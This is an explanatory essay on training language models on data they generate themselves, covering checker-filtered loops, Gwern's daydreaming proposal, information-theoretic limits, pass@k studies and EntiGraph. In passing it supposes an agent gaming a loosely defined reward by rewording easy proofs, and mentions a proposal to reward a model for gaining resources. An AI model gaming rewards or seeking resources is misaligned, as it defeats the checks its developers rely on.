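# Training language models on structured data they generate themselves: knowledge discovery and safety

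## What is proposed, and the loop it relies on

Self-generated data is text that a language model writes and its developers then use to train the same model or a later version of it. Developers already train models this way in mathematics and programming. The wider proposal is that a model could repeatedly write structured data, keep the good part and train on it, and so gain knowledge that no person gave it. Whether it could depends mainly on how the good data is selected, and on what counts as new knowledge.

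### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about 0.8 of an English word. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and keeps shifting the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the average of

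−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. A false sentence counts for as much as a true one in this sum. The model picks up facts because human text is full of them and because they help to predict what follows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It yields a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly.

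Post-training makes the base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people's preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic test of correctness, such as a comparison with a known result in mathematics (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). With either kind of score, the model learns from text it wrote itself, so the proposal is a smaller step from ordinary practice than it sounds.

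Training a model on data it generates itself does not use a stronger teacher, unlike distillation, in which developers train a student model on a stronger model's output. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the best models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, Yang (2026) reports that a model can improve its own pretraining with data it generates from a fixed stock of human text, without distillation from a ready-made, instruction-tuned model.

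### The supply of human text

Yang lists reliance on human data as one of three limits on present systems, and the finite supply of that data is one of the main reasons to look for other sources. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text fit for training at around 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for the gain from reusing text. A summary by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock, and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when training sets would include all of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, keeps the range for the stock and expects that, on current trends, the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

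A rough calculation gives a similar date. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, estimates that a leading model needs on the order of ten trillion tokens. Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate ten trillion tokens become 300 trillion in about three and a half years. But such dates have moved before. In 2022 Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, then pushed the date back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than edited collections and that models tolerate several passes over the same text.

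The growth may also slow, because reinforcement learning needs far less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, generated trillions of tokens in reasoning training that started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. That is roughly a hundred thousand generated tokens for each human-written one. The reduction depends on checkable answers, which most human text lacks.

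### Structured data and the four steps

Structured data is data in a form that makes its parts and their relations explicit. A theorem with a machine-checked proof is the strictest example. The following lines, in the proof language Lean, state that the sum of two even numbers is even and name the method of proof:

```
theorem add_evens (a b : ℤ) :
    2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by ring
```

A program called a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, whatever anyone thinks of the theorem. A program listed with its inputs and outputs can also be checked. For example, anyone can run the Python expression `sorted(xs)[-2]` on the input `[4, 9, 7]` and confirm that the output is `7`.

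Linked facts such as (Franz Kafka, born in, Prague) and (Prague, capital of, Czech Republic) are just as neatly structured, but their form guarantees much less. No program can tell from the entries alone whether Kafka was born in Prague, and a careless rule that joins the two entries would make him a native of the Czech Republic, a state founded in 1993, more than a century after his birth. Structure makes items easy to combine and compare, but it makes them easy to verify only when a calculation can show whether they are correct.

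Each round of the loop consists of generating data, checking it, storing what passes and training the model on it. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model might write eight attempts. A checker, meaning whatever decides which items to keep, then runs each attempt on a few lists and compares the results with the expected ones. For other kinds of data, the checker might be a proof checker, a laboratory experiment, a vote among several answers or a model acting as judge.

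If three attempts pass, the storing step puts them in a database with the task and their provenance (a record of which model wrote them and what checked them). In the training step, developers fine-tune the model on the stored items or use the check results as scores in reinforcement learning. The updated model then writes the next batch.

One of the three could well be `sorted(xs)[-2]`. It works on any list of distinct numbers, but for `[9, 9, 4]` it returns 9, and if the task meant the second-largest value, the right answer is 4. A checker that tries only lists of distinct numbers will pass it every time, and the training step then makes the same mistake more likely in the next round. The steps after the check use its result without testing it again, which is why so much of the argument about the loop is about checkers.

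### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Programming tasks come with tests, but the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed a much looser loop for ideas in general. *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) asked why language models with such wide knowledge had apparently made no major breakthrough. (Readers disputed the premise at the time, and developers have claimed discoveries since.) Gwern suspected that the models lacked two faculties. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn from what it has just worked out. It also computes only in response to a prompt, whereas a person's mind keeps working in the background. Gwern linked this background thinking to the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that becomes active when a person is not concentrating on anything, and to the experience of a pun or a forgotten worry suddenly coming to mind.

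His remedy is a background process that runs as follows:

1. A program retrieves two pieces of stored text at random, each holding some concept or fact.
2. A generator model receives both, with the instruction to find a deep and non-obvious connection. The prompt suggests lines of attack, such as whether the two are abstractly analogous, whether they pose a similar problem in different fields, and whether some revealing tension exists between them.
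3. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 on novelty, coherence and usefulness, with a short justification.
4. Results that score well go back into the store, where later draws can pair them with something else, and developers may train on them.

The last step is meant to keep the process from running out of material. A store of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a million items give about 500 billion pairs, and each new item adds a million more. Gwern sees little need to draw three or more items at once, since a good pair becomes a single item that can itself be paired. He cites a 2021 model by the economist Charles I. Jones to show that such recombination need not dwindle. In the model, innovation continues steadily even though researchers pick the easiest ideas first.

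Almost all pairs are useless, which makes the process expensive. Based on the human case, Gwern tentatively suggests a ratio of less than 20 to 1 as an upper bound on the extra cost. In the same passage he says that a good solution might cost about a hundred times as much per task, which is hard to reconcile with that bound. Neither figure comes from a measurement, but the reasoning that follows requires only that the cost be high. Few users will pay many times the price for an occasional insight, so the natural buyers are researchers and the developers themselves.

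The insights would be most valuable to developers as training data. A company could run a slow, expensive daydreaming model, collect the insights its critic accepts, and train small, cheap models on them, which would also get around the limited supply of human text. Gwern adds a commercial reason, which is that competitors would struggle to copy these insights. They can copy a model by training on its replies to their questions, but they wouldn't think to ask about a connection between two remote subjects.

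The weak point is the critic. Gwern relies on the generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. But a pun only has to make people laugh, whereas a hypothesis about a disease can be novel, coherent and apparently useful and still be false. Because valuable results are rare, even a small error rate can fill the store with mostly worthless items. Suppose one pair in 10,000 yields something valuable, and the critic accepts all of those but also 1% of the rest. The store then gains about a hundred worthless items for each good one. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and wonders whether its results need outside review before they are saved.

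Researchers have since built similar systems. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a cycle of "dream", "judge" and "rewake" stages, in which a model moves far from its original response and then returns to a coherent one. Its tests measure how much the ideas differ from the ordinary response and how novel an outside model rates them. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) is closer to the random pairing. Base models that continued a text without stopping degenerated within a few hundred tokens. When the subject was changed periodically, judging models found the output more surprising and more connected.

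*Interrupting the Loop* also tested a different rule for choosing tokens. The rule roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences absent from the training text, but inside a generation loop it produced no detectable difference from ordinary sampling at the level of ideas. New wording therefore doesn't show that the ideas are new. A model did rate some ideas as surprising, which is some evidence that they are unusual but very little evidence that they are true.

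### Data reproduction

Gwern thinks the problem is that nobody asks the model the odd questions. Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, attribute it to the training data. They use "data reproduction" for the general cycle in which a model and its surroundings generate data X, some form of feedback selects a part X′, and retraining on X′ produces the next model. This is the four-step loop, except that X may include users' questions and sensor readings. A loop that takes in such data is not closed in the sense that matters for new knowledge, because a closed loop receives no new observations or human judgements from outside while it runs.

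Wen and colleagues argue that if human examples and preferences fix what counts as good, the model stagnates, getting better at recombining familiar concepts but seldom going beyond them. Users who reward safe, expected replies will get more of the same, and training on unfiltered output can end in model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over successive models. Their formal definition of this trap uses pₜ, the distribution of the data selected in round t, and D, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The model is in the trap if D(pₜ, pₜ₋₁) ≤ δ in every round, for some small δ. It escapes into what they call expanded data reproduction if the average of D(pₜ, pₜ₋₁) over many rounds stays above some positive threshold Δ.

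These definitions do not quite capture the idea. A model that alternates between cookery and chess commentary changes its data greatly from round to round without making progress. Steps smaller than δ can also add up to a large change if they are all in the same direction. And D does not measure truth, so a drift into nonsense would count as expansion. The formulas measure only change, so the feedback that selects X′ must determine whether the change is progress.

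The cure that Wen and colleagues propose is the language game: a set of participants, human or artificial, who share a context, each have a range of permitted moves, and receive rewards under rules that can themselves change. The idea owes something to Tom Schaul's work on Socratic learning, in which a system improves through language alone. Three features are supposed to keep the data moving:

- Role fluidity: participants switch between roles such as teacher, student and critic, so that the model has to pose questions and test answers as well as give them.
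- Reward variety: several standards apply at once, for instance factual accuracy and imagination, and the model has to produce data that trades one off against the other. (A more drastic proposal would reward a model for gaining resources.)
- Rule plasticity: new constraints or tasks enter over time, as when a negotiation suddenly falls under a revised law, so that no single strategy wins for long.

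In a simulated laboratory, for example, agents would propose hypotheses and occasionally receive contradictory data that they must explain. Eventually people all over the world would take part, and their contributions would keep bringing outside input into the loop.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. In its table comparing language games with older ways of producing data, language games get the top mark on every criterion, but Wen and colleagues assigned the marks themselves. All three remedies act on the variety of what the model writes. Only reward variety also changes how that writing is checked, and it adds standards without a reliable way to apply them. Wen and colleagues concede much of this. They warn of illusions of discovery, which are ideas that seem original but that nobody has verified, and warn that real discoveries may be hard to tell from reworkings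 of existing knowledge.

### Three kinds of new knowledge

That line is easier to draw if we separate three things people call new knowledge: rearrangements of known facts, consequences deduced from known facts, and facts that require observation.

Rearranging known facts means changing their form or order, as when a model turns an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. People learn nothing from this that is not already in the article, but the model may gain a good deal, because it often cannot reliably recall a fact mentioned only once in pretraining. Yang uses the method to teach a model the contents of small, specialised collections. The rewriting can introduce errors, so *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) stresses that generated text must stay grounded in its source. Gwern's analogies and puns are mostly rearrangements of this kind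 too.

Deduced consequences follow from what people already know, though nobody may have drawn them yet. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The necessary arithmetic had been known for centuries, but finding the two factors was still a discovery. Checking them takes a few minutes with pencil and paper. Proofs are also deduced consequences, as are the results of most programs, since the output follows from the code and the input. A loop without outside information has the best prospects with this kind of knowledge, because a calculation can serve as the checker.

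Facts that need observation include the melting point of a new alloy and the effect of a drug on blood pressure. Existing text may suggest a likely answer but cannot confirm it. The line between these facts and those that can be deduced is not perfectly sharp, because researchers can use a simulation to predict the alloy's melting point from physical laws and simplifying assumptions. The prediction may be excellent if the assumptions are good, but researchers still have to melt the alloy to check them.

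Gwern's generator might rearrange published facts to propose that a drug for one disease would help against another. Even if the critic gives the proposal a score of 10, someone outside the loop has to give the drug to patients to find out whether it works. A closed loop can store the proposal, train on it and repeat it with growing confidence without ever testing it.

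## Whether a model can learn anything new from its own output

A common objection to the loop is that a model cannot teach itself something it does not already know. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defends self-improvement but accepts that training without outside feedback cannot create information that is not already in the model. How much this rules out depends on what "information" means.

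### The data processing inequality

The mutual information I(X; Y) between two uncertain quantities is the number of bits that knowing one of them gives, on average, about the other. Suppose Z depends on X only through Y. The data processing inequality is then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing data Y can lose information about an unknown X but cannot add any. Suppose X is whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and yes and no are equally likely at first, so learning the answer provides one bit of information. If the published trials Y provide 0.3 bits about X, a summary or argument Z based only on those trials can provide at most 0.3 bits.

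In the loop, Y is the model's current weights and Z is its weights after a round of training on its own output. That output depends on the current weights and on random numbers unrelated to the drug, so retraining cannot give the model more information about the drug than it already had, however the developers arrange the data.

### Training on unfiltered samples

A second calculation shows that raw output has nothing to teach a model even about arithmetic. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to a text x. The gradient ∇ log p(x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make x more likely, and training on x takes a small step that way. If x comes from the model itself, the average step is

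Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ p(x) · ∇p(x)/p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible texts. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time, and that one adjustable number (the log-odds of "Paris") sets these probabilities. Training on a "Paris" sample raises this number by 0.2 units, and training on a "Lyon" sample lowers it by 0.8. "Paris" comes up four times as often, so the changes cancel on average.

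Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach the same conclusion for training that runs to completion. If a successor R trains on samples from a model Q, its average loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The entropy H(Q) does not depend on R. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q, so the loss is lowest when R is identical to Q.

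Both results assume unlimited samples drawn exactly according to the model's own probabilities. A finite batch adds random drift, which has no tendency towards correct answers. Sampling at a lower "temperature", a setting that favours likely tokens, pushes the model further towards the answers it already gives most often, whether or not they are correct.

### What a check adds

If developers train only on the samples that a checker accepts, the steps no longer cancel. The average of ∇ log p(x) over all samples, with rejected ones counted as zero, equals ∇P(accepted), where P(accepted) is the share of the model's samples that pass, so training moves the weights in the direction that makes passing more likely.

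Carried to completion, it moves the model from p(x) to p(x | accepted). For each accepted text the probability grows by the same factor, 1/P(accepted), and for every other text it falls to zero. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is therefore

D = −log₂ P(accepted) bits

If 5% of samples pass, each accepted sample carries about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of information from the checker. If one in a thousand passes, each accepted sample carries about 10 bits, but the model needs a thousand attempts on average to produce one. If the model never produces a correct answer, there is nothing to accept. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument that no algorithm of this family can make progress in that case.

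The number of bits measures how strictly a checker selects, whether or not it selects well. A checker that accepted only answers in French would also supply 4.3 bits if 5% of the answers happened to be in French. One that accepted 5% of the answers by lottery would supply none, because the accepted answers would be distributed just like the rest. (The formula assumes that the verdict depends only on the text.)

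When the checker is an experiment, it can provide information about the outside world, and the loop is no longer closed. A proof checker's verdicts, however, follow from fixed rules, so someone with unlimited time could work them all out in advance and would learn nothing from the 4.3 bits.

### Information for observers with limited computation

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win, but no one knows the answer because working it out would take too much computation. Axioms likewise determine which theorems have proofs, but mathematicians still spend years looking for those proofs.

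*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory ignores this difficulty. Its main example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength by learning only from the rules and its own games. AlphaZero's weights hold megabytes of learned material about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. But a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm generates all of it, so on the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

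Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Consider programs P that assign probabilities to some data X and run within a time limit T. The best one, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data with its help. The length |P*| is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity": the structure that an observer with time T can learn. The remaining bits are whatever still looks random to that observer. In practice, the researchers train a neural network on the data and take roughly the area between its loss curve and the final loss. The area is large if the network keeps improving for a long time, and small if it learns everything at once or nothing at all.

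One experiment used elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under each of three equally short rules. Under rule 15, which gives a periodic pattern, they quickly learned the little there was to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result was effectively random for them. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high.

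The order of the data also mattered. Models trained on chess games from Lichess picked up more structure when the final position came before the moves than when it came after. Both orders contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but inferring moves from a position is harder than replaying them. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend transformations that are hard to reverse for generated data.

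This answers the objection for deduced consequences, since computation can turn a short set of rules into data from which a limited model can learn a great deal. It gives less support to the wider proposal, because epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful or describes anything real. What a model learns from rule 54, for example, may apply only to rule 54. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, and the loss-curve estimate is a heuristic. They also prove that computation can produce almost nothing but apparent randomness, as in a pseudorandom number generator.

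### Whether closed loops must degenerate

Zenil and colleagues are much more pessimistic. According to their subtitle, self-improvement is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal hypotheses. But they conclude only that matching its own output does not in itself improve a model, and they reject some stronger claims. Their mathematics does not show that every closed loop must degenerate.

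In a simple model, error can approach zero even if outside data doesn't keep a fixed minimum share in every round, contrary to one claim. Each round mixes an outside distribution, with share α, into the current model's distribution, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they approach zero, but so does the error, which after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, outside data fades too fast, and the error never falls below half its original size. With no outside data, the error doesn't shrink.

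The calculation assumes that each model imitates the previous one, except for what it learns from outside data. This assumption fails when a checker judges the model's output, so Zenil and colleagues exempt self-play in chess and Go (where the rules decide who won), proofs accepted by a sound checker, and programs scored by running them. In these cases a model can write nearly all of its own training data and still improve.

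They also agree with Finzi and colleagues that how much information a learner gets from data depends on how much computation it can do. If one of 1,024 closed boxes holds a prize, the contents of the boxes completely determine the prize's position, which is worth 10 bits. A learner with time to open only half of the boxes gets 5.5 bits on average. With more time, it would get more from the same boxes.

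The disagreement is largely about which loops matter. AlphaZero played games with fixed rules and clear results. Zenil and colleagues are mostly concerned with loops in which one family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, so that a rising score may reflect the family's growing agreement with itself. Gwern's daydreaming loop is open to this objection because it uses a language model as its critic. Science is also harder than chess because researchers often have to work out what to measure as they go. A self-improving system would therefore have to improve its own tests as well.

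### Schaul's closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, sets out what a closed loop would need in order to keep improving. He imagines an agent that learns inside a sealed system while an observer outside judges its performance. The observer cannot pass these judgements in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute, such as a reward function that someone built into the system at the start. If the agent's inputs and outputs are both language, Schaul calls the process Socratic learning. It has three conditions:

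- Feedback: the substitute must be informative, must agree with what the observer wants, and must go on agreeing as the agent changes.
- Coverage: the agent must keep producing a wide enough range of data. Good feedback cannot ensure this, because a critic may rank the right answer above every wrong one while the agent never happens to write it.
- Scale: the system needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul expects this limit to be temporary if computing power keeps growing.

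His example is a search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system contains a proof checker such as Lean, a collection C of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection L of lemmas. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in C, and may add statements to L. Over time it might learn to break theorems into reusable lemmas and prove more of C. If the agent proves the Riemann hypothesis, the observer stops the system.

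Information theory does not forbid this. If a proof exists, a program that tried every possible proof in order of length would eventually find it, but it would take far too long. Learning has to shorten that search enough to make it practical. Coverage is the most doubtful condition, since the agent could fill L with easy lemmas that don't help it find the proof. The reward also needs a strict definition of "new", or the agent could keep earning points by rewording proofs of one easy theorem. Schaul adds that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, so the example favors Socratic learning more than most subjects would.

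Such a system could rearrange known facts, and with a sound checker it could deduce consequences that nobody has drawn before, but it could not find the melting point of a new alloy. This is consistent with Schaul's opening claim that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if the three conditions hold. Accurate feedback about melting points would have to include measured values, which someone would have had to obtain before sealing the system.

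### Sharpening

Even where a self-training loop could in principle discover something new, current training may only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Huang and colleagues develop this account, which they call sharpening. In their view, a model contains "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. When a model is better at judging responses than at generating them (the generation–verification gap), training can use its judgement to make good responses more likely.

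They write r(y | x) for the model's own rating of response y to prompt x, and β for the strength of a penalty on moving away from the original model. The best new model is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(y | x)/β)

In the simplest case the rating is the log-probability of the response, and the formula raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1/2, it cubes the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1, so three answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% end up at about 54%, 23% and 23%. If the first answer is right, the model becomes more accurate without gaining any new information, but if that answer is wrong, the model gives it more often.

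Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the one to which the model itself gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also helped on a subset of the tasks. Their guarantee for the fine-tuning method requires the original model to already give good responses a reasonable probability, a condition called coverage. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid this requirement.

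### Success over many attempts

One way to test whether training has done more than sharpen a model is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it almost certainly solves both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second never. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, while pass@256 has fallen from over 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve one of the problems that the base model could.

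Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to about 1,024 attempts per problem. In all three areas, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

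Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model with enough attempts may guess a correct number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appears in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program must pass every test. The researchers read only small samples, but guessing does not look like the main explanation.

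They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions and could solve nearly all the problems the trained model could. In contrast, a model distilled from the worked solutions of DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that the stronger teacher supplied solutions that reinforcement learning had not found.

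### Claims of real expansion

ProRL, a training method from NVIDIA, is the best-known challenge to this conclusion. Its developers argued that base models match trained models only in subjects they already know well, and that longer training can greatly expand what a model can do in others. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model comes to dominate. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, which lets the model keep changing.

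In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at NVIDIA themselves, tested the ProRL models question by question. They allowed at least 1,024 attempts per question for the models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The smaller OLMo comparison, limited to mathematics, used 256. The counts below show how many questions each model solved at least once.

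| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Chance accounts for some of the losses and gains, since a model that solves a question once in 2,000 attempts will often miss it in another 2,000. But chance alone would not explain why ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48.

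A first-attempt score can mislead, because the base model sometimes catches up with or overtakes ProRL when both get more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached only 30% and the base model 40%. ProRL kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle through the largest number of attempts shown. Wu and colleagues find that expansion happens, but that it is uncommon and losses outweigh it.

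### Why coverage falls

A fall in pass@k does not prove that a model has learned nothing new, because the usual training method would lower it anyway. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Developers typically sample eight attempts per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly be correct. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still makes the solutions the model already favours more likely and other solutions rarer.

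Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Updating the model only on problems with no correct attempt so far raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. These updates have no correct answers to reinforce, so they work by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, although it comes from one fairly small model.

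*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally, where training commits it too early to one approach. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified setting why a penalty for moving away from the base model can fail to prevent such losses. The penalty must be weak if the model is to improve much, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the best responses have become exponentially rare. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

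### New combinations of old steps

Later results depend a good deal on what the researchers counted as new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's final choice of output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning builds real reasoning ability in a 7-billion-parameter model but mostly makes sampling more efficient at 32 billion. This inference is indirect because it rests on the method's advantage over fine-tuning narrowing with model size.

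Results on deliberately unfamiliar problems are mostly discouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had already seen two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but models that had learned only the separate skills did not improve at all. This lack of improvement conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

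Sharpening can nevertheless bring new problems within reach, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts will usually all fail. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem more than a third of the time. The model could already do every step before this training, but in most tests the whole problem would have counted as beyond its ability.

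The line between sharpening and discovery therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, including any proof of the Riemann hypothesis short enough for it to write. With enough attempts it would produce such a proof, along with an astronomical number of false ones. If training made the proof likely enough to find, mathematicians would still consider it a discovery. To reach such a proof by sharpening, a training loop would have to raise the success rate on short problems first and then use the improved model on longer ones. The losses that Wu and colleagues measured are a serious obstacle, because if one round makes a solution too rare to sample, the next round can't use it.

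## How a model turns what it has read into structured training data

Reinforcement learning requires checkable answers, which books and reports rarely include. Developers can instead teach a model the contents of such a text by having a model rewrite it in many forms and training on the results. This helps because a model learns little from reading a text once.

### Why one reading teaches so little

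Suppose a local history contains the sentence "Lena Marsh designed the Orvane bridge", and nothing else in the training text mentions Marsh or the bridge. A training step on this sentence makes "the Orvane bridge" slightly more likely after "Lena Marsh designed". It does much less to make "Lena Marsh" a likely answer to "Who designed the Orvane bridge?", where the bridge comes before the name. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse.

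According to *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025), a model must be trained on hundreds to thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it. The paper compares a 13-year-old, who has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens of language, with leading open models, which were trained on 15 trillion tokens, at least 150,000 times as many.

A model can learn a well-known subject such as linear algebra from textbooks, lecture notes, forum arguments and working code, which explain the same ideas in different ways. But a new branch of mathematics might be covered only in a few textbooks, and a company's internal procedures only in one manual. Training a model on that manual many times mostly teaches it the manual's wording. Generated text is meant to supply the missing material, such as lecture notes and forum arguments.

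### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues built a method called EntiGraph to do this. Their source was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection of 265 articles and short books, mostly science fiction and journalism, with 1.3 million tokens in total. EntiGraph processes each document as follows:

1. A language model reads the document and lists its important entities, such as people, places, objects and concepts. For an article on American dentistry, the list includes fluoride and enamel.
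2. The model receives the document again with two or three of these entities, and writes about how they are related in that document.
3. It repeats this for many other pairs and triplets, and the developers collect all the resulting text.
4. They continue the pretraining of a second model on this text, mixed with some ordinary web text so that the model keeps its general abilities.

The entities and their relations form a graph, and each piece of writing describes a small part of it. The number of parts grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so the model has a new subject for each piece without anyone having to think of one.

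The method turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, or about 350 for every original token. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the result and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without access to the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Training on the original documents alone lowered accuracy slightly, to 38.15%, perhaps because repeating a narrow set of texts so many times damaged the model's general command of English.

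Paraphrasing helped much less. The researchers had a model rewrite the documents repeatedly at three levels of difficulty, and stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was rising far more slowly than with EntiGraph. A paraphrase of the dentistry article still discusses fluoride and enamel in the same order and for the same reasons as the original. EntiGraph also produces text relating entities that the article mentions pages apart.

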